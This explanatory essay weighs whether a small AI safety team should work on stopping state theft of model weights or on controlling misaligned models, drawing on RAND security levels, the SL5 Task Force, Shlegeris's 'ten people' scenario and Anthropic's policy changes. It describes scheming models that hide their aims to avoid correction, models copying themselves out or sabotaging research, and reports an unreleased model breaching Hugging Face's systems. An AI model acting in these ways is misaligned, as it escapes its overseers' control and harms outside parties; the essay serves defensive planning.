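# Should a small AI safety team work on stopping state theft of model weights or on controlling misaligned models?

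## What choice does a small safety team face?

AI companies employ safety teams of researchers and engineers who try to keep the company's models from causing serious harm. These teams are usually small compared with the rest of the company. A team with little money, little computing power and few allies has to choose which of four dangers to work on. A foreign government may steal the company's most capable model. A criminal group, a rival company or a lone hacker may steal it. An employee with authorised access may steal it or put it to harmful use. The model itself may act against its developer's intentions.

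People who plan for this situation disagree mostly about whether a small team should try to stop theft by a foreign government. Some hold that a company in a hurry cannot pay for security good enough to stop a leading state, so the team should work on other risks instead (the affordability argument). Critics answer that the team's other safeguards no longer apply once a model is stolen, so work that ignores state theft protects little (the theft objection). Which side is right depends partly on how much a few people can get done inside a company and partly on how hard each kind of attacker is to stop.

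### Weights, misalignment and control

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, its weights, until the model performs well. In the most advanced models, the weights take up terabytes of storage. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, singled them out for protection because they embody the computing power, data and research that went into the model. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights avoids that investment. To use the model, they need only its architecture, the layout of the network, which they might infer from the weights, and the computing power to run it, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words).

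Theft also lets someone use a model without the company's safeguards. While a company runs a model on its own servers, it can filter requests, keep logs and close accounts. A thief who runs a copy elsewhere avoids these controls, and can train the copy further until it stops refusing harmful requests. The company cannot recall the copy. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model among the most capable of its time.

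A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developer did not intend. A model could become misaligned because training rewards whatever earns a high score, so it may learn to pursue the score instead of doing the task the developer wanted. Even people who work on preventing a catastrophe caused by misalignment disagree about how likely one is. Rohin Shah, who heads work on the alignment and safety of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that the arguments make catastrophic misalignment plausible, and so worth considerable effort, but do not show that it happens by default. One of his reasons is that companies train models on tasks lasting perhaps a week or a month, whereas a plan to take over the world would require much longer-term aims.

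A misaligned model is scheming when it hides its aims to gain power or avoid correction. Such a model might do nothing suspicious until it had the power to succeed, so good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about what a model would do later.

Control means measures that keep a misaligned model from causing catastrophe, in case alignment research fails to give the model the right aims. Shah thinks most of the danger from misaligned models arises inside the company, where a model receives permissions that the version sold to customers never gets.

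### Ten people on the inside

Buck Shlegeris, who works on control at the research group Redwood Research, sorted the conditions a safety team might face into four regimes in *Ten people on the inside* (January 2025). The most favorable is the "safety case" regime, named after the structured, checkable argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. In this regime, a developer meets a standard so strict that AI would pose minimal risk overall if every developer met it. For Shlegeris, this means the chance that the developer's AIs escape in the first year of deployment is below 1%, and below 5% if the model tries pretty hard to subvert the safety measures. He thinks it fairly likely that competition will stop developers from holding themselves to anything like this.

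Two of the other regimes involve a rushed developer, one whose competitors leave it little time or money for safety. The rushed reasonable developer takes the risk seriously but is too rushed to be careful. The rushed unreasonable developer is incompetent at safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them. The last regime is existential war, in which the developer is fighting a hostile nation, or AIs, and does not care whether it loses to the enemy or to its own AI. Shlegeris says little about this regime except that a developer in it should act much more aggressively. Presumably, theft by that enemy would matter about as much as a takeover by the model.

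Priorities matter most in the two rushed regimes, because a developer that aims at a real safety case has to deal with all four dangers anyway.

Shlegeris's main scenario concerns a rushed unreasonable developer. The company professes concern about AI risk, but only ten people in it are really worried about catastrophe from misaligned models. They have some freedom because the company, like many start-ups, lets staff act on their own initiative, but they have very little political capital. They must make it easier for the company to let them continue than to fire them, which limits what they can build in two ways. First, it must use few resources. Shlegeris sometimes imagines the team with 3% of the company's computing power. Second, it must require almost no effort from colleagues, who will undo any measure that makes their own work harder. The team can make its tools as complicated as it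 likes, provided nobody else has to deal with the complexity.

He sees three jobs for these people: gathering concrete evidence of risk, putting safety measures in place, and doing alignment research aimed at a model that humans could reasonably defer to. If several careless companies are equally advanced, he would have the ten concentrate first on keeping their own company from causing a catastrophe, since people at other companies can do the research that benefits everyone. If one careless company is clearly ahead, safety-minded people at the companies behind it should perhaps concentrate first on research that the leader could adopt.

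Shlegeris's scenario is a thought experiment, and his own field is low-budget safety measures. People with experience inside AI companies also objected to it. One commenter, whom the others call Zac, thought Shlegeris far overestimated the influence and resources such staff would have. Much of the argument that followed was about the 3%. Ryan Greenblatt, who had developed many of the ideas with Shlegeris, explained that ten people in a research staff of about a thousand would naively get 1%. He had argued for more because some of their requests, such as computing power to monitor how the company uses its own models, would look sensible to colleagues who did not share their worries.

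Shah, also in the comments, started from the same 1% and lowered it to about 0.3%, or 1% for an unusually well-chosen group, because safety teams don't use much computing power and a company like this one would presumably value their work less than other researchers' work. Another commenter compared the 3% with OpenAI's promise to give its "superalignment" team 20% of the computing power it had secured by 2023, spread over four years, and guessed that 3% of a leading company's total would now be more. The arithmetic supports the guess. Spread evenly, the promise comes to 5% of the 2023 stock each year, and 3% of the current stock exceeds that once the stock has grown by more than two-thirds. The commenter added that OpenAI broke the promise.

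The highest of these guesses is ten times the lowest, and nobody in the exchange offered data. But Shah did not think the exact number mattered much, because he believed a team could do useful safety work with 0.3%. He objected more to the other limit, saying there are "approximately zero useful things" a team can do without making someone's work harder, because production systems are complicated and their builders face many constraints. He later allowed one likely exception, reviewing the company's internal use of its models after the fact, which would disturb some people's work but probably not by much. A second commenter agreed, arguing that any change to a system that only just works needs a benefit large enough to justify the risk of breaking something.

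Shlegeris replied that he had mostly internal uses of the model in mind, and that Shah was generalising from Google, whose production systems are more complicated than most. He conceded that some of the ten would need hustle and political skill that are unusual among AI safety people. Shah also thought that information flows badly by default in any fast-moving organisation of more than a thousand people, and that having to chase colleagues for it already burdens them. He was willing to bet that more staff at Anthropic and OpenAI would agree with him than disagree. Other commenters thought a company might go further and wall its teams off from one another, stop hiring people who worry about misalignment, or move its most advanced work into a small trusted group that excludes the ten.

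Shah's 2026 interview strengthens his side because he is describing a company he believes cares about safety. A model like Google's Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements, and a change meant to improve safety can break others that nobody had considered. A company can therefore make only a few safety improvements at a time, and outsiders are better off treating it as apathetic even when it isn't. If that is true of Google DeepMind, ten people at a careless company should expect to get even fewer improvements made.

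The dispute matters for preventing theft because better security tends to make colleagues' work less convenient. Some of the experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts the number of people with access to the low tens. A ten-person team that cannot change how others work cannot make that cut by itself, whatever its share of the computing power.

### Attackers and security levels

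Thieves range from hobbyists to national intelligence services, so RAND defined five classes of attacker by "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5). It also defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to withstand the attacker class with the same number. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the attacker definitions and applies them to the theft of research ideas. The staff and budgets below are for a single operation.

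| Security level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Staff and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | OC2: professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists; also insiders, who have fewer resources but start with access | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
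| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state services and state-sponsored groups | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion |

RAND's claims of protection are weaker towards the bottom of the table. It says an SL3 system can "likely thwart" its attackers, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of its attackers. In the affordability argument, state-proof security means SL5. RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024, though its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since set out a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities to run trained models.

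States appear in two rows of the table, OC4 and OC5. The leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but OC5 covers only the handful they care about most. A company that reached SL4 would therefore still be exposed to a state, but only one willing to make stealing its model a top priority. The budgets probably make the defender look safer than it is, because states reuse their tools, so one more operation costs them much less than the full price of the capability. The upper rows are more reliable, because RAND's experts agreed far more about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do than about OC4 and OC5.

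The table does not fully cover two of the small team's worries. The OC3 row includes an employee who steals the weights, but not one who uses access granted by the company to cause harm with the model without copying it. The table also has no row for a misaligned model. Some of the barriers to human thieves, such as hardware limits on how much data can leave the servers, would also hinder a model that tried to copy itself out of the company, but they would not prevent harm it could cause without leaving those servers.

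### Who owns which task

Security and safety are often the work of separate teams. RAND wrote its 2024 report for information security teams, and it lists defences those teams ordinarily handle, such as protecting networks, passwords and data centres, vetting suppliers and screening staff. A safety team typically studies how models behave and how people can oversee them. Insider misuse concerns both teams. A security team would normally run the programme that looks for disloyal employees, but recognising harmful use of a model takes people who understand the model.

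An entry in *Bronson Schoen's Shortform*, a discussion thread, suggests that the ten people should prioritize work that the teams building more capable models will not do anyway. This test works fairly well for ranking the four dangers. Companies have always had a commercial reason to keep criminals and competitors away from their models, so someone outside the safety team is probably already working on that. In a company that does not take misalignment seriously, there may be no one else working on control.

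RAND observes that discussions of commercial companies often leave out top-priority state operations, so the security team may have neither the orders nor the budget to plan for state theft. That neglect is a reason for the safety team to take up the problem. But ten researchers who study model behaviour have few of the skills needed and no authority over the data centres.

They can ask the company, for example, to give its security team the power to refuse compromises that other departments want, which RAND requires for SL4. Such a request takes almost no computing power, but it uses up political capital, and the ten have little of it. Even Shah's team has only an advisory role. He can take an objection to his manager, who can recommend against launching a model, but Google's chief executive can overrule them both. Shah advises people who want something from an AI company to spell out exactly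 what it should do and why this will not damage its other priorities. A small team could probably make that case for the cheaper kinds of security. It could not honestly do so for SL5, because RAND's benchmark puts security well ahead of keeping the product available.

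## What would it take to stop a state from stealing the weights?

The SL5 benchmark in RAND's 2024 report adds 17 measures to the requirements of the four lower levels. Most of them are meant to ensure that terabytes of data cannot get out unnoticed.

### What SL5 requires

The developer keeps every copy of the weights either on a network with no connection to the outside world or in special hardware. Training and any research that needs direct access to the weights happen on the isolated network. Data is rarely taken out, several people must approve each transfer, and no more than 50 gigabytes may leave in a month by all routes combined. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take 20 months to leave. But a compressed copy can work nearly as well as the original, so RAND advises developers to assume that the effective size of the weights is at most a tenth of their full size. At a tenth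 of its full size, the same model could leave in two months if the reviewers approved every transfer without noticing what it held.

A model that customers use over the internet cannot sit on an isolated network, so RAND proposed special hardware for it. The idea resembles how certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, protect extremely sensitive cryptographic keys while using them at scale. They keep the keys in hardware security modules, sealed devices that use a key on request but never reveal it. RAND's equivalent for AI would be a tamper-proof device that holds all the weights, answers queries and allows limited further training, but has no function for outputting the weights. Engineers would have to prove mathematically that the critical components are correct (formal verification) instead of relying on tests.

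SL5 restricts suppliers and staff as tightly as it restricts data. The developer writes its own software or gets it from an extremely reliable source, such as a national security agency, and applies a similar rule to hardware. Nobody, however senior, works with the system alone. Executives and people who handle sensitive material get bodyguards and counterintelligence support, which makes it harder for a foreign service to threaten or extort them. SL5 also includes these measures from the lower levels: a security team of about 100 people, extensive screening every six months for staff with access to the weights, and a reliability programme like the one for US personnel who handle nuclear weapons.

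Armed guards protect the site at all times. Staff inspect every device on the isolated network, perhaps weekly, for drill holes, replaced cables and hidden equipment, and they physically remove or disable cameras, speakers and wireless parts. The protection must match what the US government requires for its most sensitive classified information. The developer also maintains eight independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail.

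In 2024 no developer could have bought all this. RAND knew of no existing hardware module for models, and it left open basic design questions, including whether and how the modules should synchronize weights across many chips during training. Confidential computing, which SL4 already requires, protects data while a chip is working on it. Versions for AI chips existed, but they were not ready for production and did not protect against someone with physical access to the chip. RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that achieving all of it would probably take help from the national security community. But RAND had tried to leave out anything that needed novel research or might prove infeasible, so "not possible" meant mainly that nobody had built the parts.

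### Progress since 2024

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is making the most direct attempt to fill the gaps. Its members include security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. In *Security*, its co-lead Thiergart (2025) described a group of around 40 people that wanted American developers to have the option of SL5 within three years. By March 2026, about 100 people were working on the technical side. The task force wants companies to be able to adopt SL5 within six months of deciding to, but does not expect them to adopt it now.

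*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the task force's first draft, and it starts with the things that take longest, such as buildings, chips and the ability to vet staff. Under the standard, a company does its most sensitive research on a network that is cut off from the outside world but can link several sites through encrypted lines. The most capable models sit inside that network in "weight enclaves", each confined to one facility, where only tested and signed code can run. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, to keep the weights in even if other defences fail. Larger transfers travel on encrypted physical media. These restrictions could prevent a developer from training one model across distant sites, or force it to carry updates between buildings, perhaps once a day.

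Thiergart and colleagues list several problems that they have not solved:

- Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, whereas the draft wants the AI chip to do both itself. Chip makers need years to add such features, so a developer must ask for them long before it needs them.
- A company's own vetting may not be enough to keep out foreign agents, in which case it would need the government's help or new legal powers.
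- Nobody can reliably detect malicious material that a capable attacker has hidden in outside data. This gap matters more for sabotage than for theft, but closing it would take a research breakthrough, so SL5 in the task force's broader sense is no longer only an engineering job.

RAND's position has changed since 2024. In August 2026 it concluded that developers could build SL5 data centres for trained models today with proven technologies. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, devices that let data through in only one direction. These centres would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company could not run a popular chatbot from one, and the design does not cover training. RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping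 as the next step, which suggests that its confidence rests more on engineering judgement than on a working example.

Government work is at an earlier stage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, analyses threats and gaps and gives basic recommendations. The law firm Wiley, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), traces the draft to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. The agenda for a NIST workshop (2026) lists talks on the task force's SL5 standard, a RAND standard for SL3 and a data centre framework from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

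In 2025, RAND's lead author, Sella Nevo, proposed a far larger programme than all this in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. The White House would coordinate defence, intelligence and science agencies, which would first build small pilot facilities and then full-scale ones owned by the government. Some developers are working on individual components. Pattern Labs and Anthropic, for instance, have published design principles for confidential inference, running a model inside protected hardware so that its weights stay secret while in use.

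### Money

A rushed developer would need money and time to reach SL5, and the work would slow its research. Money now looks like the smallest of these three obstacles.

Nevo put the cost of full-scale SL5 facilities at "tens of billions" of dollars. He gave no breakdown, so the figure is a rough order of magnitude, and some of it may cover buildings and chips that a developer would buy anyway. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. If SL5 cost $50 billion, that would equal about nine months of revenue at that rate and less than 6% of the commitments. A year earlier, when Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion, the same sum would have equaled about nine years of revenue.

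The company still made an operating loss in the third quarter, so it doesn't have $50 billion to spare. But it is already spending far more than that on infrastructure, so a leading developer that wanted SL5 badly enough could probably finance it. Smaller developers could not. A ten-person safety team would have to persuade its company to pay.

The policy researcher Miles Brundage had made a similar point in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* in early 2025, when the companies were much poorer. In his view, security is a burden mainly because it slows a company down. No leading company was then more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so a measure that slowed research by 50%, or annoyed researchers so much that they left for a rival, would be untenable. Some traditional methods are unavailable however much a company spends. For example, frontier companies cannot require everyone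 to have a US security clearance, because they depend on many non-citizens.

### Calendar time

Published estimates for reaching SL5 cluster around the end of the decade.

| Source | Estimate | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Perhaps five years to develop and deploy the critical measures | About 2029 |
| Thiergart, May 2025 | The option of SL5 within three years | By mid-2028 |
| Nevo, 2025 | Two to three years of coordinated government effort | 2027 or 2028 |
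| Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026 | The option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, then up to six months to switch it on | 2028 to 2029, or slightly later |

Some of these dates are targets and others are forecasts. The task force's target has, if anything, slipped slightly since it first announced one. Nevo's shorter estimate assumes a government programme that goes beyond NIST's drafts and workshops. Greenblatt, Shlegeris's collaborator, is more pessimistic than any of them and doubts that any company could reach SL5 within four years without a crippling loss of productivity. Even on the optimistic view, a developer starting from ordinary commercial security needs at least a couple of years, because it has to wait for buildings and chips.

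Companies may build the models that most need SL5 before they can reach it. Thiergart and colleagues say SL5 is mainly for a company that is close to fully automating AI research. They note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, and that Anthropic's chief executive has suggested AI may be only a year or two from building its own successor. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect this sooner than OpenAI does. In their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, they forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. If the forecasters and the task force are both right, the model most worth stealing will exist for a year or more before any company can protect it at SL5.

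Models that are good at mathematics and programming could narrow the gap by speeding up formal verification and rewriting insecure software. They would do less to reduce the time needed to construct a shielded building, manufacture a new chip or vet several hundred employees. A developer that wants to keep the option open should therefore start with those slow items, as the task force recommends, even if it puts off the rest.

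### Slower research, and slower safety research in particular

Strict security slows all research inside a company, but it may slow safety research most. Researchers have no general theory for proving that a model is safe, so much of their work consists of testing the newest model, training it in different ways and looking for failures. Control depends heavily on this work because measures that contain an older model may fail on a newer one. SL5 works by restricting access to the newest model, which could slow this research.

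Under the task force's draft, a researcher who wants to study what happens inside that model has to work in a weight enclave, where every program must be tested and signed before it runs. Her usual software may not qualify. RAND noted that popular tools for this kind of research break its rules even at SL3, because they give full access to the weights. She may not be able to take large results out of the enclave, in case they contain too much information about the weights. She has to wait for one approval to run an experiment and another to use a new tool, and she faces further delays if the security system locks her account by mistake.

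She also gets less help from colleagues and AI models. If the company divides information between teams, she can discuss her work with fewer colleagues and sees fewer of their results. She can make only limited use of the newest model as a research assistant because the company does not yet trust it. This loss is modest while models are worse than she is at research, but it becomes severe once they are better. The draft would let AI models run experiments, but only in confined environments outside the enclaves.

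A company can soften these effects. The draft applies its strictest rules only to models that the developer has designated as needing SL5 protection, so researchers could still work fairly freely on older or smaller models, though they might miss problems that appear only in the newest ones. SL5 would also help the safety team in some ways. Thiergart and colleagues think defences against states overlap substantially with defences against a misaligned model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the developer's systems. But SL5 could make control research much harder for a small team whose main asset is access to the model, even if another department did all the security work and paid for it.

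Nobody has measured the size of the slowdown, because no company has tried SL5. There was a smaller slowdown in the summer of 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that the company temporarily slowed its scaling to meet its own standards for monitoring, alignment and security, and paused some training for two weeks. A leading developer will evidently accept some delay after a serious incident. But a two-week pause is much less than the 50% slowdown that Brundage considered untenable, and it is little evidence of whether a company would accept a permanent slowdown.

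### Would SL5 stop a state?

The 32 experts RAND interviewed, from government, the security industry and AI companies, disagreed about whether SL5 would achieve its purpose. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would be enough against every attacker. Others thought no system could ever be a significant hurdle to a top-priority operation by a leading state. SL5 would waste money and research time if the first group is right, as would any attempt to stop such an operation if the second group is right.

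The experts also disagreed about which measures matter most, and the disagreement grew at the higher levels. A developer that wants to implement only half of SL5 can find out fairly easily which measures are cheap, but the experts cannot tell it which half matters. The most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that most hurt productivity, collaboration and culture.

Brundage accepts that it is extremely hard to defend anything against a state, so he proposes that companies defend less and focus on the weights. He argues that a company cannot keep its research ideas from a determined state for long, because an employee can remember an idea and pass it on in a sentence. Weights take up terabytes, and almost nobody needs to handle them directly, since customers and most researchers only need the model's answers. A company could therefore keep the weights in a secure system that lets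 only certain kinds of data through, at a limited speed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues support the first half of this argument. They found that research ideas are harder to protect than weights, and that protecting ideas is likely to interfere more with productivity.

Because model weights are large, limiting how fast data can leave a server could make them much slower to steal. One of RAND's example systems limits a server's output to 400 kilobytes an hour. At that speed, a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years to leave, or nearly 30 years if a tenth of the data were enough. However, RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some considered it incredibly useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate use. How practical the limit is probably depends on what the model is for. A company has to let out a great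 deal of data if it sells answers to millions of people, but not if it keeps its best model for internal research. Thiergart and colleagues expect developers to get a growing share of a model's value from internal research as they approach automating it.

Brundage's examples of successful security are weaker than his argument about size. He points out that nobody has detonated a stolen nuclear weapon in New York, and that certificate authorities routinely protect keys worth billions of dollars. But guards can leave a warhead in a bunker for years, and a key fits on one small device. A company has to run its model's weights on many chips at once, and RAND had no finished design for doing that inside sealed hardware. Brundage's claim that companies could share the costs is more persuasive. If governments and donors paid for better confidential computing and well-documented security software,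 every developer could use the results, and a rushed developer would have less to build itself.

A state might also avoid having to steal the weights by training its own model on the target model's answers, a method called distillation. Brundage thinks that people overstate how well this works and that an attacker will sometimes still want the original weights. He does not claim that protecting the weights would protect every useful secret.

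### The weaknesses in cryptography

All these designs rely on encryption, and some of it has turned out to be weaker than previously known. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer encryption methods based on different mathematics. Both companies will move their systems to these standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

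This gives anyone guarding weights another urgent task. The task force's draft calls for two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, on every line between sites. That protects against a flaw in one supplier's product, but not against a flaw in mathematics that both products use. The draft had already left unresolved whether a company can secure long-distance lines against a state at all. The weaknesses have always existed, so a state that discovered one earlier may already have used it.

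The announcement also complicates the time estimates. RAND's definition of a top state attacker includes skills years ahead of public knowledge, and two companies' models have now helped produce knowledge of that kind, so a benchmark written in 2024 may underestimate what attackers will soon be able to do. On the other hand, the companies cut several years from a major security project once they had a strong enough reason, and they worked closely with the US government on the disclosure. They have also tightened security around their most capable models, though they did not say to what level. But changing encryption mostly means replacing software, so this is only weak evidence that they could build SL5 facilities much faster than expected.

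### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise

In 2025 neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had a firm plan for SL5. Nevo complained that OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Google DeepMind recommended only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Its highest recommendation was roughly SL4, for models that do AI research with almost no human involvement.

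Google has since raised its standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", according to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The new level adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, but it still doesn't cover state attackers. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google may also go ahead with a dangerous model at a lower level of security than the framework recommends if it judges that level adequate, for instance because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. If every developer reasoned this way, they could all stay at the same low level.

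OpenAI's promises are harder to compare with RAND's levels. Its *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous capabilities into High and Critical. A Critical capability requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. Theft is already a concern at that stage, since a state can steal an unreleased model. But according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 version, the company had not yet specified which safeguards a Critical model would require.

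Stopping a state from stealing the weights became a practical question in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model rated Critical, its highest level of danger. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human guidance at each step. OpenAI said the rating required stronger safeguards, but it was still revising its safety framework, including the rules for Critical models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had disclosed the rewrite two weeks before it announced Astra's rating.

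Anthropic, which had once planned to protect its most capable models against state attackers, has since changed its policy.

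## Why do some planners put state-proof security last?

Anthropic still regards theft by states as dangerous. It has stopped promising to prevent such theft by itself, for reasons that make up most of the affordability argument. In full, the argument has five premises:

1. State-proof security would slow a developer down a great deal.
2. The developer's competitors would not accept the same slowdown.
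3. A careful developer that falls behind loses its influence over how AI develops.
4. A small safety team cannot change any of this.
5. Cheaper measures against other threats do reduce risk.

If all five premises are true, a small team should put the cheaper measures first and state-proof security last. All five are at least partly empirical, since someone could, for example, measure the slowdown or watch what competitors do. The premise about influence also assumes that the careful developer would use its influence well, which is a value judgement. The argument doesn't specify how much harm a theft would do, and some people who accept it expect great harm.

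### The odds of a convincing safety case

In January 2025, Greenblatt estimated that an AI company would have less than a 20% chance of producing a high-assurance safety case if, within four years, it built AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. He meant a thorough argument that the company's AI had less than a 0.25% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, over the company's lifetime.

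He thought a safety case this strict would very likely require SL5, because theft by a hostile state could raise the risk substantially even if it would not cause a catastrophe by itself. The other main obstacle was scheming. Even if all the evidence about a model looked good, which he thought perhaps 15% likely, he might still see a 3% chance that it was scheming. The company would then need another way to cut the risk more than tenfold.

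Earlier AI models could help with this work. Greenblatt thought that, under optimistic assumptions, they might add the equivalent of six years of safety and security research to the four calendar years. But most of the extra research would come from models capable enough to need safety cases of their own.

He thought a company notably more responsible than its rivals could do more good by continuing than by pausing until it could meet the standard. The pause would have to last many years and would end the company's hopes of competing. If it continued, it could use its models to reduce the danger from other companies' AI. He therefore advised people who expect very capable AI soon to plan for the rushed developers in Shlegeris's scheme.

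The 20% estimate is one researcher's judgement, and it depends on a very demanding standard, which a company could miss by a wide margin and still have made its AI much safer. The estimate is good support for the claim that a rushed company will not make the risk from its models negligible, but weaker support for leaving security until last. Loosening the standard somewhat would not much reduce the security needed against theft, because Greenblatt thought SL5 was probably necessary even for a safety case that allowed a 5% risk.

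Zach Stein-Perlman, who has tracked the safety practices of AI companies, also thinks that even a safety-focused company should not adopt SL5 unilaterally. But he calls the resulting risk large, and thinks companies without SL5 should acknowledge it rather than let people believe their weights are safe from states.

### What Anthropic promised and what it changed

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company had measures in place to keep the risks acceptable. As its models became more dangerous, Anthropic would have to protect them at higher "AI Safety Levels".

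The company never clearly defined the fourth level. People generally took it to include protecting the weights from state-backed attackers, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), an essay by Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the latest rewrite of the policy. This protection would become necessary once a model could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction, or could dramatically speed up AI research.

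The promise always had an exception, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund for the research organisation GovAI. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the second version of the policy, from October 2024, it could also do so if another developer was about to reach the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards. Since no rival had promised to keep states out, this second exception would probably have applied.

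Anthropic first put the third level into effect in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models gave novices little help with chemical and biological weapons. Before doing so, it narrowed the range of insiders it had to stop.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept the third-level protections as its own commitment, moved SL4 to the recommendations for the industry, and dropped the promise to pause. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong protections that it could lower if competitors did not match them, and it now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. It did not lower any protection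 already in place.

The company cites a collective action problem. If one developer paused to improve its protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, repeats this reasoning and keeps SL4 as a recommendation. An April revision clarified that Anthropic can still pause whenever it thinks that appropriate.

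Anthropic therefore gave up something less than state-proof security, since SL4 is not meant to stop a state's top-priority operations. At the threshold for automated research, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that stolen weights would not make a catastrophe significantly more likely, even in the hands of teams backed by top-tier states. It then says, slightly oddly, that this would probably take security roughly in line with SL4, not SL5. Anthropic adds that the right level depends on which attackers remain outside any credible agreement on safety.

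### Karnofsky's reasons

Karnofsky is not a neutral source. He has worked full-time at Anthropic since January 2025, mainly on this policy, and he is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. In 2023 he helped METR, a non-profit that assesses AI models, develop the general idea of such policies. He stresses that his essay gives his own views, and he takes significant responsibility for the change.

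Karnofsky's main reason is feasibility. When he wrote, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the fourth-level capabilities within two years. He saw no plausible way to withstand state-backed attackers by then unless the company paused development, possibly for years, or restricted its models so tightly that the effect was similar. He cites RAND's 2024 verdict that SL5 was not possible, but that verdict does not cover SL4, so the support for his view on SL4 is mainly his own judgement.

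Karnofsky also thinks an unattainable target did harm inside Anthropic. Staff could either gamble on ambitious projects that would probably fail, or improve security step by step and hope the deadline stayed far away. Everyone knew that declaring a model to be over the capability threshold could oblige Anthropic to stop while its rivals continued. Karnofsky says this created enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think this pressure led the company to make any unreasonable calls.

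Karnofsky's third complaint is about the kind of security the old policy favoured. To reach the third level, Anthropic concentrated on a few measures to protect the weights, especially limits on outbound data. He considers those limits a fairly good bet, but he worries that the company neglected the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that help against many threats at once. He still calls weight security extremely important, and he accepts some blame for having stressed it so much. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he discussed how the difficulty of stopping the strongest attackers affects what is most worth prioritizing.

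Karnofsky doubts that a pause by one company would alarm governments into acting, because a company can be unable to show that a risk is low long before it can show that the risk is high. His example is the weapons risk that led Anthropic to adopt its third level. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks that a developer that stopped in such circumstances would look deluded and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire. He does not rule out a pause in some future situation, but he does not want to promise one in advance.

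### Anthropic's security plans since the change

Anthropic now publishes its security goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It describes them as public goals rather than hard commitments, and reports on whether it has met them. The 19 October 2026 version has two goals related to theft. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic wants to have comprehensive records of its critical development work and to use AI to search them for signs of theft, sabotage and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. By 1 July 2027, it wants to have made most of a long list of ordinary security improvements.

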